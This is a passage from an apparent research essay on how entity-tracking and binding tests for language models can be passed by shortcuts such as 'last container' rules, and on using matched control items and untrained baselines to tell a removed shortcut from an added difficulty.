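The first Llama 7B model provides a more direct check. It scored 97.9% on boxes that no operation had affected and 4.3% on the rest. The prompt, vocabulary and answer format were the same for both, so none of them can explain the difference on its own. But for an unaffected box the model only has to copy a phrase from the description, while for an affected box it may have to combine objects from several sentences into one complete list, so it could follow each object correctly and still fail to assemble the list.

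Some failures on the boxes are certainly real. For example, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* traced errors with removed objects to a mark inside the model.

### Do the stories contain shortcuts?

The stories involve only one relation, an object's location, and each object has one location at a time. The words for containers are never used for objects, and a story never has two containers of the same kind. A solver that links each object to its latest container therefore scores 100% without distinguishing any relations, so the results provide no evidence about multi-attribute binding.

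Simpler rules also do well. The table gives their expected scores on the explicit version, assuming all the stories have the same structure as the printed examples.

| Level | Last container in the story | Last container in the sentence that last names the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% |
| Models' mix of questions | 55% | 100% |
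| People's mix of questions | 78% | 100% |

Drożdż and Heilbron tried to control for recency by varying which object the question was about. If people relied on recency, they should have done better on objects mentioned later, but they did not do significantly better. However, at level 4 the first and third objects end up in the same container, which is also the last one named. The last-container rule gets those two right and the second one wrong, so it wouldn't produce the trend they looked for.

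The rule's 78% falls between people's two averages, and its 55% is almost exactly what the smallest OLMo 2 model scored on the explicit version. These matches may be coincidences, since people also made mistakes at level 1, where the rule makes none. Scores for each object at each level would show whether people or models were using the rule. The rule can't explain the strongest results, such as the 93.5% that the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B scored on the explicit version.

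The implicit version also has shortcuts. At level 1, the wrong continuation takes the object from a container that the story never mentions, so a model can answer correctly just by recognising the container that the story does mention. Choosing whichever of the two containers the story named more recently gives the right answer in seven of the 11 printed examples. At level 2, however, the wrong continuation repeats the phrase "the wallet from the bag" from the story, so a model that succeeds there is doing more than copying phrases.

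The rule in the last column of the table is harder to dismiss, because applying it requires finding the right object. But it doesn't require inferring any state that the text leaves out. Drożdż and Heilbron introduce entity tracking with a box that a reader knows must be empty because its only key is gone. None of their printed questions requires an inference like that, but the version of the boxes task that moves a box's contents without naming them does.

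The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A small model may be able to look up an object's latest location in a short story, but keeping track of a dozen operations and listing everything in a box takes a larger model or more training on code. The tests also differ in their questions, scoring, length and choice of models, so we can't conclude from comparing them that natural wording made the difference.

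### Telling a removed shortcut from an added difficulty

A designer could turn one test into the other by changing one feature at a time. The first step might keep the boxes but ask "Where is the glass?" instead of asking what Box 4 contains. Later steps could offer two answers to choose from, reduce the number of operations and finally rewrite the text as a story. If the same model takes every version and its score jumps at one step, the feature changed at that step was lowering its score.

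When a test changes two features at once, the cause of any change in score is unclear. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) also tested Pythia on short stories about moved objects, but balanced which location came first and last. In one story, David watches Marta move the wine from the garage to the fridge and later goes to get it. Pythia 6.9B favoured the right location 60% of the time and Pythia 12B 68%, where chance is 50%. These figures are averaged over all of training, including its early stages. They may be low because the balanced order removed a shortcut, or because the model had to infer what David knew.

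A matched item can separate these explanations by keeping the surface form of the test and removing the step in question. Rivière and colleagues did this by asking about the same stories without mentioning anyone's beliefs, as in "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". OLMo 2 13B generally did better on these location questions, and improved on them earlier in training, so inferring beliefs evidently made the test harder.

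For a binding test, the matched item should have the same surface difficulty but nothing to bind. The separated and flipped sentences of Bogdan and Lindsey come close, although they make binding easier instead of removing it. Other controls need different matches:

| Control | Demand it may add | Matched item with no binding demand |
|---|---|---|
| Invented city names | Reading and copying strange words | One person with one invented city, among other invented words |
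| Many people | Searching a long text | One person with one city, with filler to the same length |
| Strict answer format | Producing the format | The same format, with the answer given in the prompt |

Suppose invented names lower a model's score on Version B from 85% to 70%, but on the matched items only from 99% to 97%. Difficulty reading and copying the names probably accounts for about two of the 15 points lost. The rest could come from losing a cue based on world knowledge, or from unfamiliar words being harder to keep apart. The matched items also need to be hard enough that not every model scores 100%, because otherwise they can't measure the difficulty of reading and copying.

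Measures with low demands also need a check for bias. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) found that untrained models got about 42% on an entity-tracking test scored by probabilities, far above chance, because the lengths and frequencies of the answer options affected the result. Even the trained models did best on items with five operations and worst on items with none. Running an untrained copy of a model exposes this kind of bias and takes little compute. Pythia 70M's score of 53.5% suggests that the story continuations have no large bias of this kind overall.

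The check matters most when comparing small models. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on Britannica text beat models trained on the BabyLM collection by 22 points on entity tracking in one run and 17 in another, but did worse on grammar. One would want to know the same models' untrained scores before crediting the training text with better tracking.

Comparisons with people need matched conditions too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. In a later study, models given a few worked examples did at least as well as people.

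In the story experiment, people were at a disadvantage because they had to answer quickly after reading, apparently from memory, while a model could refer back to every word. Their 13% error rate on explicit level 1 questions must reflect inattention, forgetting or time pressure, because those stories have only one object and one container, with no others to confuse them with. That is more than a third of their 35% error rate at level 4. People with unlimited time and the text in front of them are more useful for finding bad items, because an item is probably ambiguous if careful readers disagree about the answer.

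Error types can help distinguish a shortcut from an added demand when total scores can't. In the story about Sophia's key, the right answer is the box. A solver that copies the first location would answer "basket", and one that takes the last container would answer "bag". The implicit version offers only one wrong answer, so it can't distinguish these rules. If a control has only added a demand, a model should make more errors of other kinds, such as badly formatted answers or words that aren't in the text.

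Rivière and colleagues found an error that looks more like a binding failure. When asked who had put an object in its first location, OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the person who moved it later. This bias lasted throughout training and remained in the final model when both questions used the verb "put". The model often identified where the object started and ended, so it apparently tracked the object without linking each person to the right action.
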